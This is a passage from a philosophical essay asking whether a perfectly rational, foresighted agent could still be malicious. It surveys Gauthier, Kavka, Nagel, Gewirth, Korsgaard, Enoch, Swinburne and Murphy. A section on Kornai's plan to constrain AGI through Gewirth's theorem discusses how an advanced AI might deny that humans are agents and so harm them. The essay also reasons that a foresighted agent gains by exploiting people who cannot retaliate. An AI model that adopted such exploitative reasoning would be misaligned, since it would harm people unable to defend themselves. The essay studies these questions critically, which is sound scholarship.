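Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, that they recognise one another 80 per cent of the time (*p*), and that cheats fool them 20 per cent of the time (*q*). Then *p*/*q* is 4, above the 2.5 needed for constrained maximisers to do better than cheats. A constrained maximiser expects 1.7 and a cheat 1.4. If cheats succeeded 40 per cent of the time, the constrained maximiser would expect 1.6 and the cheat 1.8. If cheats succeeded only 20 per cent of the time but just one person in ten was a constrained maximiser, the figures would be 0.98 and 1.08. Gauthier accepts that nobody should be a constrained maximiser in a world of Fooles. Even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, *p* has to be more than twice *q* for them to do better than cheats.

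This model leaves out one kind of accident, in which an honest person trusts another honest person who wrongly distrusts her and robs her. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model and still finds the argument defective. He thinks the argument applies only to a single actor who joins a population following fixed rules. The formula keeps *r* the same while the newcomer decides whether to be honest, but she could not treat *r* as fixed if everyone else were deciding too.

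Gauthier's approach comes closer than Hobbes's to supporting a disposition free of malice. If other people can see malice and avoid anyone who has it, a prudent person has a reason to get rid of hers, not just hide it. But in Gauthier's model people benefit from a reputation for keeping bargains, and someone could keep every bargain she made while relishing the misfortunes of people who had no bargain with her. One such person is the sleeping stranger, who has nothing to offer the agent at the switch.

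Perfect transparency would not help people like the stranger either. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed computer programs that could read one another before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that cooperates only with players who would defect if it did not. It cooperates with its own kind, but when it meets a player who cooperates no matter what, it defects and takes the 5, because that player is harmless.

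### What foresight takes away

Hobbes's answer to the Foole depended on nobody being able to foresee other people's mistakes. An agent with perfect foresight can foresee them and rely on them. It knows which allies will go on trusting it and for how long, and whether anyone will copy its methods.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon asks Socrates to show why anyone with such a ring should still be just. Hume's "sensible knave" relies on good judgment rather than a ring. He accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but thinks the wisest man keeps the rule and takes advantage of all the exceptions. Hume replies, among other things, that knaves who intend to cheat in moderation give in to temptation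 and get caught. A knave with perfect foresight would never misjudge an exception. The shepherd and the knave both want gain, but an agent with the same foresight would be just as safe if it wanted to see people suffer.

Foresight also undermines cooperation in the repeated game. Suppose Tom and Rosa both know they will fish the bay for exactly ten nights. On the tenth night neither has any future dealings to protect, so both steal. On the ninth night they know they will both steal tomorrow whatever they do now, so honesty gains them nothing and they both steal then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier night. Each ends up with 10 instead of the 30 that ten honest nights would have brought.

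They need not know which night will be the last, because the argument works whenever both players know some upper limit. The philosopher Gregory Kavka seems to have been the first to notice this. The encyclopedia gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who are certain they will do business no more than a trillion times. In theory, they could reason backwards from the trillionth sale and never trust each other. According to the encyclopedia, this is hard to believe of real people, who cannot work out exactly when their remaining future together becomes too short to matter and are not certain that the other is rational. In some models, a slight suspicion that the other player may reward cooperation is enough to keep both cooperating until near the end. The encyclopedia notes that it may seem unfortunate to attribute our ability to cooperate to deficiencies in what we know or can work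 out. Two agents with perfect foresight, each sure that the other was rational, would not have these deficiencies.

The result is less bleak if only Tom can see the future. Rosa does not know when the fishing will end. She leaves Tom alone unless he robs her, and retaliates from then on if he does. Over ten nights Tom would get 14 by stealing from the start and 30 by staying honest to the end. His best plan is to stay honest for nine nights and rob her on the tenth, which would get him 32.

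All this assumes that Rosa can hit back. Tom stays honest only if *w* is at least his gain from one robbery divided by the difference between his payoffs from a successful robbery and a feud, which was (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If Tom buys guard dogs and a night of feuding then leaves him with 3, the fraction rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 1. Feuding is now no worse for him than peace, so he has nothing to fear from Rosa's threat. The Foole had this in mind when he spoke of a man who could ignore the power of others. Hobbes thought that nature makes men equal, and that even if it did not, men who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. But that gives a man a reason to accept equal terms only if he needs peace with the others.

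Defenders of the prudential argument can still appeal to risk, character or transparency. The appeal to risk is the weakest. An ordinary burglar should worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the householder will wake up and catch him, but a burglar with perfect foresight knows whether that will happen.

The appeal to character comes in two versions. The first is that people cannot switch cruelty on and off, so a man who beats his dog in private will one day lose his temper with a customer. An agent with perfect foresight would know whether this would happen. It would count the lost customer against beating the dog if so, and otherwise would have nothing to fear. In the second version, the wrongdoer loses something immediately. The Socrates of the *Gorgias* thought that he damages his soul, and Hume thought that the knave gives up peace of mind and the pleasure of reviewing his own conduct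 in exchange for trinkets. Foresight does not weaken this version, because the loss does not depend on uncertainty. But the argument works only on an agent that has such peace of mind to lose. Hume admitted that it would be hard to convince a man whose heart did not rebel against the knave's way of thinking, and he did not think that reason could supply the missing feeling.

Transparency also survives perfect foresight, because it depends on what other people can see. An agent that always blushes when it lies can foresee the blush but may not be able to prevent it. But Gauthier's calculation was about averages, and foresight would let the agent treat each person differently. Suppose that in the example above one constrained maximiser in five is a poor judge of character, who trusts cheats and distrusts honest people. An agent that knew which ones they were could rob them for 5, deal honestly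 with the other four-fifths for 3, and get 1 from everybody else. Its average would be 0.5 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3) + 0.5 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 1.7 for a consistently honest person.

The agent averages 2.2 only if it is sincere with the good judges of character, at least until the deal is done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why one player should expect another to carry out a visible intention if there is a benefit in ignoring it. If the agent cannot bind itself to its intention, the good judges will see that too, and its average falls to 1.4. This gives it a reason to be trustworthy with people who can read its intentions, but not with people who can't, such as a sleeping stranger.

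Sugden points out that Gauthier wanted his argument to hold for a perfect reasoner, but defended its assumptions about translucency with informal remarks about how well ordinary people read one another. Other people might not be able to read an agent with perfect foresight in the same way.

Two perfect reasoners might still cooperate in one case, when they think in exactly the same way. Tom and Rosa would then make the same choice, so it seems that they can only both get 3 or both get 1. Some philosophers conclude that they should be honest. Others reply that Tom's choice has no effect on Rosa's, and that he gains by stealing no matter what she does. The dispute is still open, but even if the first group is right, their argument gives an agent a reason to treat well only those who reason as it does.

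### Threats that have to be sincere

If an agent can benefit from being visibly trustworthy, it can also benefit from being visibly vengeful. Suppose an agent would lose 10 from an offence, and retaliating would make it lose another 3 and recover nothing. If everyone can see that the agent would not retaliate, the chance of the offence is 0.5, and the agent's expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If everyone can see that it would retaliate, the chance drops to 0.05. The agent then loses 13 if the offence still happens, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 13 = 0.65.

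The readiness to retaliate has to be visible. *Gauthier on Deterrence* (2010) explains that a threat makes an attack less likely by raising the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation. An agent that was secretly ready would still suffer the offence half the time and would also lose by retaliating, so its expected loss would rise to 6.5. With these figures, being visibly ready is better than not being ready as long as it brings the chance of the offence below about 0.38.

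The difficulty comes when the threat fails. The agent has already lost 10 and can either accept that loss or lose 3 more by hurting the offender. If nobody is watching and the offender will never be back, retaliating achieves nothing.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, discusses a far more terrible case. A nation believes that it can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, since its enemy would probably find out about a bluff. It also knows that if the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and would be wrong. Kavka draws three conclusions that he regards as paradoxical:

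1. It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do. Most intentions matter because they lead to the act, but this one has effects of its own, and if it works, the act never takes place.
2. A rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention. He knows that he would have conclusive reasons against retaliating when the time came. He can grit his teeth and vow to do it, but that doesn't give him a reason. A vengeful agent, who wants to punish aggressors at any cost to others, has no such trouble.
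3. It can therefore be right for a good agent to corrupt himself. He could put himself through some process of re-education, for instance, that would leave him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives.

A purely selfish agent can have a similar problem. Kavka mentions a small country that deters a large one by being ready to resist an invasion even if resistance would be suicidal. Being ready to resist serves the country's aims, but resisting an actual invasion would not. Similarly, the agent that stands to lose 10 knows in advance that it will have no reason to spend another 3. Kavka calls such a disposition rational in one sense, because having it furthers the agent's aims, and irrational in another, because it conflicts with the agent's own view of the reasons for acting.

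Gauthier thought that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. He argued similarly about agreements. As Darwall (2022) describes that argument, people who always try to maximise their own utility will often do worse, by that standard, than people who keep mutually beneficial agreements, so rational people should accept a different theory of what to do. If the same goes for threats, a perfectly rational agent might hurt someone even when this could no longer achieve anything, because being ready to do so had once been useful. If Gauthier is wrong, the agent has to do without the protection of such threats, become less rational, or change what it wants.

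Foresight can make the agent's position worse. Kavka begins with the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that someone who wants to deter others may be better off irrational, with fewer options, or without some relevant information. Suppose the agent can foresee which offenders would attack no matter what. Threatening them would be pointless, so the agent might save itself the 3 and reduce its expected loss from 0.65 to 0.5. But an aggressor who knew this could deliberately become someone who attacks no matter what. The agent would foresee the attack, see that retaliation would only add to its losses, and give in, so a stubborn desire for revenge would protect it better than calculation.

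This does not make every deterrent threat malicious. Kavka points out that the defender wants to have the intention in order to prevent the offence, and may strongly hope never to carry it out. We can test this by removing the pain again. If the retaliation would secretly be painless but all potential attackers believed it would be dreadful, a defender who only wanted deterrence would be delighted. The same is true in another of Kavka's examples, where the defender leaves retaliation to a machine that launches automatically.

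The re-educated defender is different, at least if the process made him want aggressors to suffer. Painless retaliation would disappoint him. He now wants harm as an end, so he is malicious, although he had an excellent reason to become so. (If the process had instead made him care about keeping his word at all costs, the harm would be only a means.) It can therefore sometimes be in someone's self-interest to become malicious. Kroon (2022), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, mentions a possible way to block this conclusion. Perhaps senseless revenge cannot be among the ends of a genuinely rational agent, because rationality involves more than serving one's ends well. This reply relies on substantive rationality, and the question no longer depends on the costs and benefits of revenge.

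### Getting ahead

Suppose Tom wants only to do better than Rosa, so he values each night at his takings minus hers. An honest night is then worth 0 to him, since they both get 3, and a night when both steal is also worth 0, since they both get 1. Robbing her while she is honest is worth 5. The minimum weight he must put on the future to stay honest is now (5 − 0)/(5 − 0), or 1. If he discounts the future at all, permanent retaliation will not restrain him, because a feud makes both of them poorer but leaves him no further behind. If he subtracts only half of Rosa's takings from his own, he will stay honest if he weights the future at about 0.78 or more.

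Such a man may be willing to pay to harm someone even if he gains nothing else. If he can spend 1 to sink a boat worth 5 to Rosa, he ends up 4 further ahead of her. He is right about what will happen, as Nussbaum's Angela is when she wants to lower her enemy's status, so he would still want to do it with perfect foresight.

A prudent adviser might point out that there are other boats in the bay, and that if Tom and Rosa ruin each other, both will fall behind the rest. That gives a man who cares about rank a good reason to avoid feuds, but not to spare a rival who cannot fight back.

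Whether Tom is malicious depends on what he would do if he had another way to get ahead. Suppose someone offers him a better boat, which would increase his catch by 5 and leave Rosa's unchanged. If he would be just as happy with that as with taking 5 from her, he wants the lead and not her loss. Her loss would be part of the lead itself, so it would not be a means to it in quite the way that the stranger's scream was a means to distracting the guard. But he would be content for Rosa to be rich as long as he was richer. If he would turn down the better boat and sink hers, he wants her to lose, and that is malice. It may be impossible to tell from his actions which he wants, because he may have no other way to get ahead, as when there is only one throne or first prize and anyone who wants it needs somebody else to go without.

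## Consistency: can concern for others be derived from being an agent?

If Tom wants Rosa to lose and she can't hit back, prudence gives him no reason to stop. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant would say he is inconsistent, because he takes his own losses seriously and hers not at all, although nothing about her justifies the difference. If they are right, an agent that reasoned without error could not be cruel, even if no one could hit back.

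In 1785 Kant proposed a test for this, which is that people should act only on maxims (the principles behind their actions) that they could will to be laws for everybody. A man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep fails the test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his own would get him nothing. The maxim "I will hurt strangers whenever I feel like it" does not fail in this way, since a world in which everyone acted on it would be terrible but possible. Kant thinks a world in which nobody helps anyone is also possible, but that no one could will it, because everyone sometimes needs help. Similarly, the agent at the railway switch could hardly will that others give it shocks whenever they feel like it. But if nothing can hurt this agent, or if it foresees that nobody ever will, it could will the law. A Kantian will answer that the agent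 should consider the law from every position, including the one on the bench. Perhaps it should, but an agent that sees no reason to do so has not yet contradicted itself. Thomas Nagel, Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard all tried to find the contradiction.

### One person among others

Nagel begins with prudence. A woman knows she will have a toothache tomorrow unless she takes a pill tonight. She is not in pain now and has no particular wish to take it. Nagel thinks she has a reason to take it anyway, because tomorrow is as real as today and she will be the one with the toothache. If she refused because it doesn't hurt yet, she would be failing to see herself as one person who lasts through time. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argues that someone who ignores other people's pain makes a parallel mistake by failing to see himself as one person among others. *Nagel's Internalism*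 explains that he uses "pure altruism" to mean that one person's interest directly influences what another does, simply because it gives the other a reason to act.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent in pain judges, "I have a reason to stop this pain." In judging this, it accepts a justification for wanting the pain to stop.
2. The agent is only one person among others, so it must also be able to make the judgement impersonally, as it would about anybody: "That person has a reason to stop his pain."
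3. The impersonal judgement must have the same content as the personal one. So it too must include accepting a justification for wanting the pain to stop.
4. The impersonal judgement does not mention which person is the agent. So anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop.

Nagel calls such reasons objective, and philosophers now usually call them agent-neutral. An agent-relative reason belongs only to someone who stands in the right relation to the thing, as when only the person with a toothache has a reason to cure it. According to Thomas, in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, Nagel charges that a sceptic who refuses to be moved by moral considerations implicitly endorses solipsism, the belief that nobody else has experiences.

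Critics can reject Nagel's third step, which assumes that one person's reason is automatically a reason for somebody else. A bidder at an auction may see that her rival has an excellent reason to bid again and still hope that he won't, without thinking that he is unreal. Likewise, an egoist can say that everyone, himself included, has a reason to stop their own pain. He then judges himself impersonally and leaves nothing out, without accepting that other people's reasons are automatically reasons for him.

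In Nagel's defence, people do not usually regard their own pain the way the egoist does. If someone grinds his heel into a man's gouty toes, the man resents it as well as disliking it, because he thinks his pain gives the other person a reason to stop. If he thinks this about his own pain, he can hardly deny it about other people's. This is a good reply to anyone who feels resentment, but an agent could try to move its foot away without thinking that the other person had overlooked a reason. Nagel eventually abandoned the argument. Thomas tries to revive it, while Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of its kind must fail.

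If the argument did succeed, the sleeping stranger's pain would give the agent a reason not to press the switch, and an agent with nothing to gain would have no reason to press it. An agent that enjoyed hurting people would have to weigh its enjoyment against his pain, and a little amusement would not outweigh a minute of agony.

But the charge of solipsism fits indifference better than malice. An indifferent agent may treat the stranger as if he were part of the bench. A malicious agent wants somebody to be in pain, and would be disappointed to learn that the stranger was a dummy. Nagel could answer that the malicious agent believes in the stranger's pain without recognising it in practice, since doing so would mean wanting it to stop, but this answer again depends on the third step.

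### A right to what one needs

Gewirth starts from less. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he does not assume that pain matters, only that agents do things for purposes. The argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* summarises, is one that each agent is supposed to go through for itself:

1. I do something for a purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
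3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to act on them successfully.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes. So I must accept that every agent has it.

Gewirth's conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those they affect as well as their own. He claims to have shown that every agent has to accept rights to freedom and well-being, not that these rights exist independently of anyone's point of view. Beyleveld (2012) defends the argument and holds that agents who reject the principle contradict the claim that they are agents.

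The main problem is in the fifth step. A goalkeeper needs to keep the ball out of the net and does everything he can to stop it, but he doesn't think the other team ought not to shoot. An agent could likewise see its freedom as something it needs and will fight for, but that nobody owes it.

Gewirth replies that if the agent denies that others ought to leave its freedom alone, it has to accept that they may take it away, and so that it may end up without freedom. According to Gewirth, this contradicts the agent's earlier claim that it must have freedom. The goalkeeper example shows what is wrong with this reply. The goalkeeper can consistently say that the ball must not go in and that the strikers may shoot, because the first statement is about what he needs and the second means that they would do nothing wrong.

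Gewirth's sixth step is stronger. Suppose the agent claims the right only for itself, on the grounds that it alone has perfect foresight. Gewirth would ask whether it would give up the claim if it lost its foresight. It would still be an agent that needs freedom and well-being, so by the first five steps it would still have to claim a right to them. Foresight was therefore not the basis of the claim. But an agent whose freedom nobody could ever threaten might have no occasion to claim a right, and then it would have none to extend to others. The philosopher Mark Murphy also doubts that arguments like Gewirth's bind a being unlike us.

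Beyleveld (1991) classifies and answers the criticisms the argument had received. He thinks the resistance to it comes from misunderstanding its method and logic. A computer can check the logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote the argument out in a formal logic of necessity and obligation. A proof assistant, a program that checks every inference, verified the proof in under a second.

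But they first had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. Among them are these:

- If an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (This strengthens Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".)
- Somebody interferes with a thing exactly when that thing is not possible.

These premises imply that the agent's freedom and well-being ought to be the case. They therefore ought to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere with them, which is what it means to have a right to them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say the first premise gives rise to an instrumental obligation. Even the goalkeeper would agree that he ought, in that sense, to protect his goal. But in their notation the "ought" is not tied to any particular person, and two lines later it has become a duty for everybody else.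 The critics' doubt about the fifth step therefore now applies to this premise. The computer proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that an agent has to accept them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory against its rivals.

If every agent did have to accept them, the stranger's right would not depend on his being able to enforce it or even knowing that someone had violated it, which the argument from self-interest could not establish. A minute's pain may not damage him much as an agent, since he still catches his train. But the shock interferes with his body without his consent, and Gewirth would presumably count that as a violation of the stranger's freedom. Even so, the principle governs only what agents do, so an agent that longed to press the switch but never did would respect everyone's rights and still be malicious.

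### Valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard's argument is about what agents value, so it bears more directly on malice. Her book *The Sources of Normativity* began as lectures, which are in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values* (2024). In them she describes a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers, the lawyer finds a later will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer could destroy the later will without anyone knowing.

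This lawyer has read Hume. She would disapprove of herself for destroying the will, but she knows this is because injustice usually does harm. This injustice would do none, so she decides that her disapproval is not a good reason to hold back. She is now inclined to do whatever is most useful. But Korsgaard points out that she can question this inclination too. It doesn't prove that she has a reason to do what is useful, just as her disapproval didn't prove that she had a reason to hold back.

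Korsgaard thinks that all human beings can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need some principle, and if they are free, nobody else can impose it on them. Kant's test is whether they can regard the principle as a law. But Korsgaard admits that passing this test does not make a principle moral. Someone who treats each passing desire as a reason has a law of a sort, and so does an egoist who looks after her own interests over her whole life. In Korsgaard's view, a law is the moral law only if it covers all rational beings.

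She gets from one to the other through what she calls practical identity, the description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living. It might be "mother", "Christian" or "railway guard". Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, sets out one version of her argument in five steps:

1. You cannot act unless you can take some impulse to be a reason.
2. You cannot take an impulse to be a reason unless it fits some practical identity of yours.
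3. You cannot adopt any particular practical identity unless you also adopt humanity as one.
4. You cannot do that unless you value your humanity.
5. So if you are to act at all, you must value your humanity.

"Humanity" here means being a creature that needs reasons to act. The third step assumes that people can give up most of their roles. A guard can resign, but he then needs another conception of himself to act on. Korsgaard argues that he needs one because he is human, and that if he did not value being human, he would have no reason to live up to any of his roles.

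John Skorupski says it would be gratifying to learn from pure philosophy that one is important, but he is not convinced. He asks why there couldn't be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. Korsgaard thinks that value is visible only to someone making a choice, and that looking for it from outside is like cracking open a person's skull to find the colours he sees. She does not claim that human beings matter from the point of view of the universe. Stern concludes that one form of this part of her argument can be made to work on its own terms, if we accept her reasons for rejecting values that exist independently of us.

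Korsgaard must still show that a stranger's humanity gives me reasons. She argues that an egoist's reasons would have to be private, and she draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only he could understand. Just as a word must mean something to other people, a reason must be able to count as a reason for other people. So if my humanity gives me reasons, it also gives you reasons, and yours gives me reasons. Critics have been quick to dismiss this step. Skorupski objects, as Nagel had, that other people can understand an egoist's reasons. They can agree that he has a reason to look after himself without thinking that they have a reason to look after him. *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* (2023) also singles out her reliance on public reasons for criticism.

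Korsgaard replies with examples from conversation. If someone calls your name, you can't walk on as you did before, because ignoring him would now be a slight. Similarly, if you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it, you hear a reason and not just a noise. That may be true of most people, but a sadist may understand the question perfectly and enjoy hearing it. And the stranger at the station is asleep, so he can't ask it.

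If the argument shows only that we must value our own humanity, it is also compatible with some unpleasant identities. G. A. Cohen, in his reply to Korsgaard, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels bound by it. Korsgaard accepts that the code gives him obligations of a kind, but thinks that if he reflected far enough he would see that he ought to give up the role. Her answer depends on the disputed step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone's, because valuing only his own might lead him to look after himself but would not lead him to leave the Mafia.

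### Agents and shmagents

Philosophers call attempts to derive norms from what it takes to be an agent "constitutivism". David Enoch thinks that even if Gewirth and Korsgaard were right about what being an agent involves, they would not have shown why anyone should care. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), he imagines someone who doesn't mind failing to count as an agent. If agents must value humanity, or have whatever other aim Korsgaard requires, this person is content to be a "shmagent", who does something very much like acting but without that aim. He asks what reason he has to be an agent instead.

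The same point applies to chess. Someone who moves the pieces with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, and we could say that he is playing "shmess" instead, but that doesn't give him a reason to play chess.

Constitutivists reply that people can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons and preparing to act on them, which is what agents do, so even the shmagent must ask his question as an agent.

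Enoch does not think this is enough, because people can be unable to leave a game and still have no reason to care about it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every afternoon may know the rules and not mind whether he wins. Some constitutivists answer that the norms of agency bind agents whether or not they have a further reason to be agents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that Enoch's objection is much weaker than people think, because both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority.

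The reply from inescapability is most convincing if agency only means having purposes, considering what to do and doing it. The agent at the switch does all of this. But it is much less obvious that agency is inescapable if it also includes claiming rights or valuing humanity. If constitutivists build those commitments into the definition, the agent at the switch may be a shmagent, and it could still foresee everything, choose its means perfectly and press the switch.

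### A theorem for machines

The mathematical linguist András Kornai hopes to use Gewirth's argument to make advanced AI safe. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean artificial agents at least as capable as humans of acting on purposes and reasoning about consequences. He argues that Gewirth's principle would bind these agents as it binds us, provided someone can formally show that Gewirth's argument is conclusive. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would then not hold for any AI system able to follow the argument.

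Kornai seeks only a limit on what such systems can do, not a prediction of what they will want, and he explains how we can know a limit without knowing much else. Suppose you have 1,000 books and want to choose the best 500 by comparing every possible selection. The number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n* is greater than 4ⁿ/(2*n* + 1), so there are more than 4⁵⁰⁰/1001, or about 10²⁹⁸, selections. A computer that checked a billion a second would need over 10²⁸⁹ seconds. We can see that the plan is hopeless without working out the exact number of selections. Similarly, we know that no AI system, however clever, will ever square the circle with ruler and compass.

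He thinks only mathematics can give the certainty required. He wants AI to be no more dangerous than the natural events that cause mass extinctions, which he assumes happen about once in 10⁸ years. He also assumes that a processor could perform at most 10⁵⁶ operations a year, so it should make no more than one fatal error in 10⁶⁴ operations. (He says he is using the Planck limit, but one operation per Planck time is about 10⁵¹ a year, which would change the maximum error rate to about one in 10⁵⁹.) He concludes that no physical lock could be reliable enough, because physicists measure even their best-known constants to only about twelve digits.

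But Gewirth's principle would not limit an AI system in the way that geometry does. Nobody squares the circle because there is no way to do it, whereas people violate each other's freedom every day. If the principle were a theorem, nobody could reject it consistently, but they could still break it. Kornai knows this, and remarks that the pain of contradicting oneself is fairly mild. For the theorem to protect anyone, several other things would have to be true:

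- The system must recognise human beings as agents. People have denied rights to their enemies by calling them subhuman, and Kornai asks what would stop an AI from doing the same to us.
- It must act on its conclusions. Kornai compares the danger to a person who knows that he shouldn't have another slice of cheesecake.
- It must not simply refuse to be rational. Robert Nozick pointed out that someone who does not mind being called irrational can go on believing what he likes.

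Kornai hopes that more rational systems would restrain the others. He would need a further theorem to support this, stating that no system of logic can be ahead of the one that proves Gewirth's principle unless it also proves the principle. AI systems that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage. He has not proved this theorem, and he calls his remarks on the subject speculative.

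The last two conditions matter less for the ideal agent at the switch, which is rational by definition, but it would still need to accept Gewirth's premises. When the philosopher E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth reduces moral evil to logical error, Kornai answered that this was the whole point. But he expects the principle only to stop AI systems from doing the worst kinds of harm, not to make them kind or give them human values.

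*Safety without alignment* (2023) reports that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have carried out the formalisation that Kornai called for, but says that much of the programme is still a research plan. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori imagine AI systems that combine a theorem prover with learned drives, and do not know which should control the other. They call this Hume's problem, and propose to test different designs in a closed environment where the systems can only prove theorems. Putting the prover in charge would deal with the cheesecake. But Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof would bind such a system only if it accepted their premise that whatever an agent must regard as good ought to be the case. A system without that premise could deny that the stranger had a right to be left alone, and the proof would not show that it had contradicted itself.

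## Knowing what is good and what suffering is like: arguments from omniscience

An agent that denies the sleeping stranger's rights without contradicting itself may still be wrong about him. If it is a fact that hurting him for nothing is bad, an omniscient agent would know it, and perhaps nobody could know it and still press the switch. Perfect foresight doesn't include knowledge of such facts, even if they exist. Philosophers of religion have therefore had to ask whether an all-knowing being must be good. Their question about God resembles the one about the agent at the switch, with fear, ignorance and bad temper already ruled out.

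### From knowing the best to doing it

Richard Swinburne (2022), in *God's Moral Goodness*, argues that an all-powerful and all-knowing person would be "best-acting". His argument has four steps:

1. Such a being knows which of the actions open to it are morally good, which are bad, and which are better than others.
2. Anyone who believes that an action is good has some motivation to do it, and anyone who believes that one action is better than another has more motivation to do the better one.
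3. People often fail to do what they believe is good, because they have inclinations that they did not choose and that do not come from reason. An all-powerful being has no such inclinations.
4. So nothing opposes this being's motivation to do what is best, and it does what is best.

Sometimes there is no best action. If stars are good and more of them would be better, a creator could always have made more, however many it made. In that case, Swinburne says, it will do something good. *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God* (Bowen, 2012) reproduces an email exchange in which Bowen pointed out that an earlier version of the argument showed only that such a being does good actions, not that it does the best ones. Swinburne agreed that he needed a stronger premise to show the latter. The difference hardly matters for malice, because on both versions the being never does anything bad. At the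 switch, it would know that hurting the stranger was bad, which would give it a motive not to press, and it would have no motive to press.

The first step assumes moral realism, since without moral truths there would be nothing of that kind for the being to know.

The second step is a strong form of judgement internalism. Swinburne defends it by saying that nobody would have the concept of moral goodness unless believing an action to be good inclined him to do it. Externalists deny this. Most internalists would not go as far as Swinburne, whose argument requires the motivation to grow with the goodness of the act.

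The third step is the one that excludes the sadist, because a taste for screams is an unchosen inclination, and Swinburne's being has none. He derives this from the being's power, not its knowledge. He argues that an all-powerful being would not be influenced by desires it had not chosen. But the agent at the switch is not all-powerful, and being rational does not free anyone from unchosen desires. If the agent loves screams, the argument does not guarantee that it will refrain from pressing, even though it knows that pressing is wrong.

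In his *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"* (2023), Swinburne holds that even God lacks perfect foresight, because nobody can infallibly know in advance what a free person will choose. God can only predict it, though far better than we can, and sometimes regrets how things turn out. Swinburne cites the verse in Genesis where God is sorry to have made humankind. The argument therefore rests only on God's knowledge of what is good and the absence of anything that might compete with it, and does not need foresight.

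A best-acting being may still cause suffering. Swinburne thinks this is sometimes right, as when a surgeon without anaesthetics cuts off a limb to save a life. An all-powerful being could save the life painlessly, so it would cause or allow suffering only if it had the right to do so and some comparable good was logically impossible without the suffering. A being could also do what is best without wanting only what is good. Suppose two actions are equally good, but one unavoidably hurts a redhead and the other a blond. A being with a slight liking for the pain of redheads could choose the first action for that reason and still be best-acting. Swinburne rules this out because the being he describes has no unchosen likings and would allow itself only feelings that are good to have, such as compassion for people in pain, or perhaps anger in proportion to a wrong.

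### Reasons a perfect being might not have

Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, does not dispute most of this. He objects that the argument requires truths about what God morally ought to do. When a man wonders whether to act on an urge to belittle a colleague, it is true that he morally ought not to. Murphy thinks there are no such truths about God. If there were, he concedes, God would know them and Swinburne's argument would succeed, but even an all-knowing being cannot know truths that do not exist. God would then never fail to do what he morally ought to do, but only because there would be nothing he morally ought to do, so nobody could predict from this how he would treat anyone.

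Murphy reaches this position through moral rationalism, which ties moral requirements to decisive reasons. If "morality" is to mean what people ordinarily mean by it, those reasons must include reasons to promote other people's well-being and protect them from harm. But such reasons need an explanation. Murphy goes through the explanations that philosophers take seriously and finds that each depends on some feature that human beings have and God lacks:

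- Hobbesians say that we should look after others because we are vulnerable and depend on them. God is neither vulnerable nor dependent.
- Humeans appeal to dispositions, such as sympathy, that people do not have simply because they are rational. God has no dispositions of that sort.
- Kantians, in the version that Murphy finds plausible, say that each of us is only one person among others, as Nagel did, and that it would be arbitrary to value only oneself. God is not just one person among others.
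- Aristotelians explain our reasons by what it is to be a good member of our kind. God does not belong to our kind.

Some Kantians say that moral norms bind every rational being as such. Murphy answers that anyone who merely asserts this assumes what is in dispute. He thinks Swinburne's best hope is the view that rational creatures have value in themselves, which gives every possible rational agent a reason to protect them. But he replies that this theory is controversial and has its own difficulties, so no one can take it for granted. He adds that if God is the source of whatever goodness creatures have, it would be odd for their goodness to constrain him. This second reply is useful only against people who believe in such a God. Anyone else who thinks the stranger's value gives the agent at the switch decisive reason to leave him alone can ignore it, but would still have to defend the theory.

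Murphy allows that God may have reasons to help people. He takes from Joshua Gert's *Brute Rationality* (2004) a distinction between two roles a reason can play. A requiring reason is one that an agent must act on unless there are reasons to the contrary. A justifying reason makes an act rational without making it irrational to refrain. A free concert in the park gives Anna a justifying reason to go. The music would explain her going, but she makes no mistake if she stays at home with nothing else to do. Smoke pouring out of her oven gives her a requiring reason to get up, and if she goes on sitting there with nothing else to do, she is being irrational.

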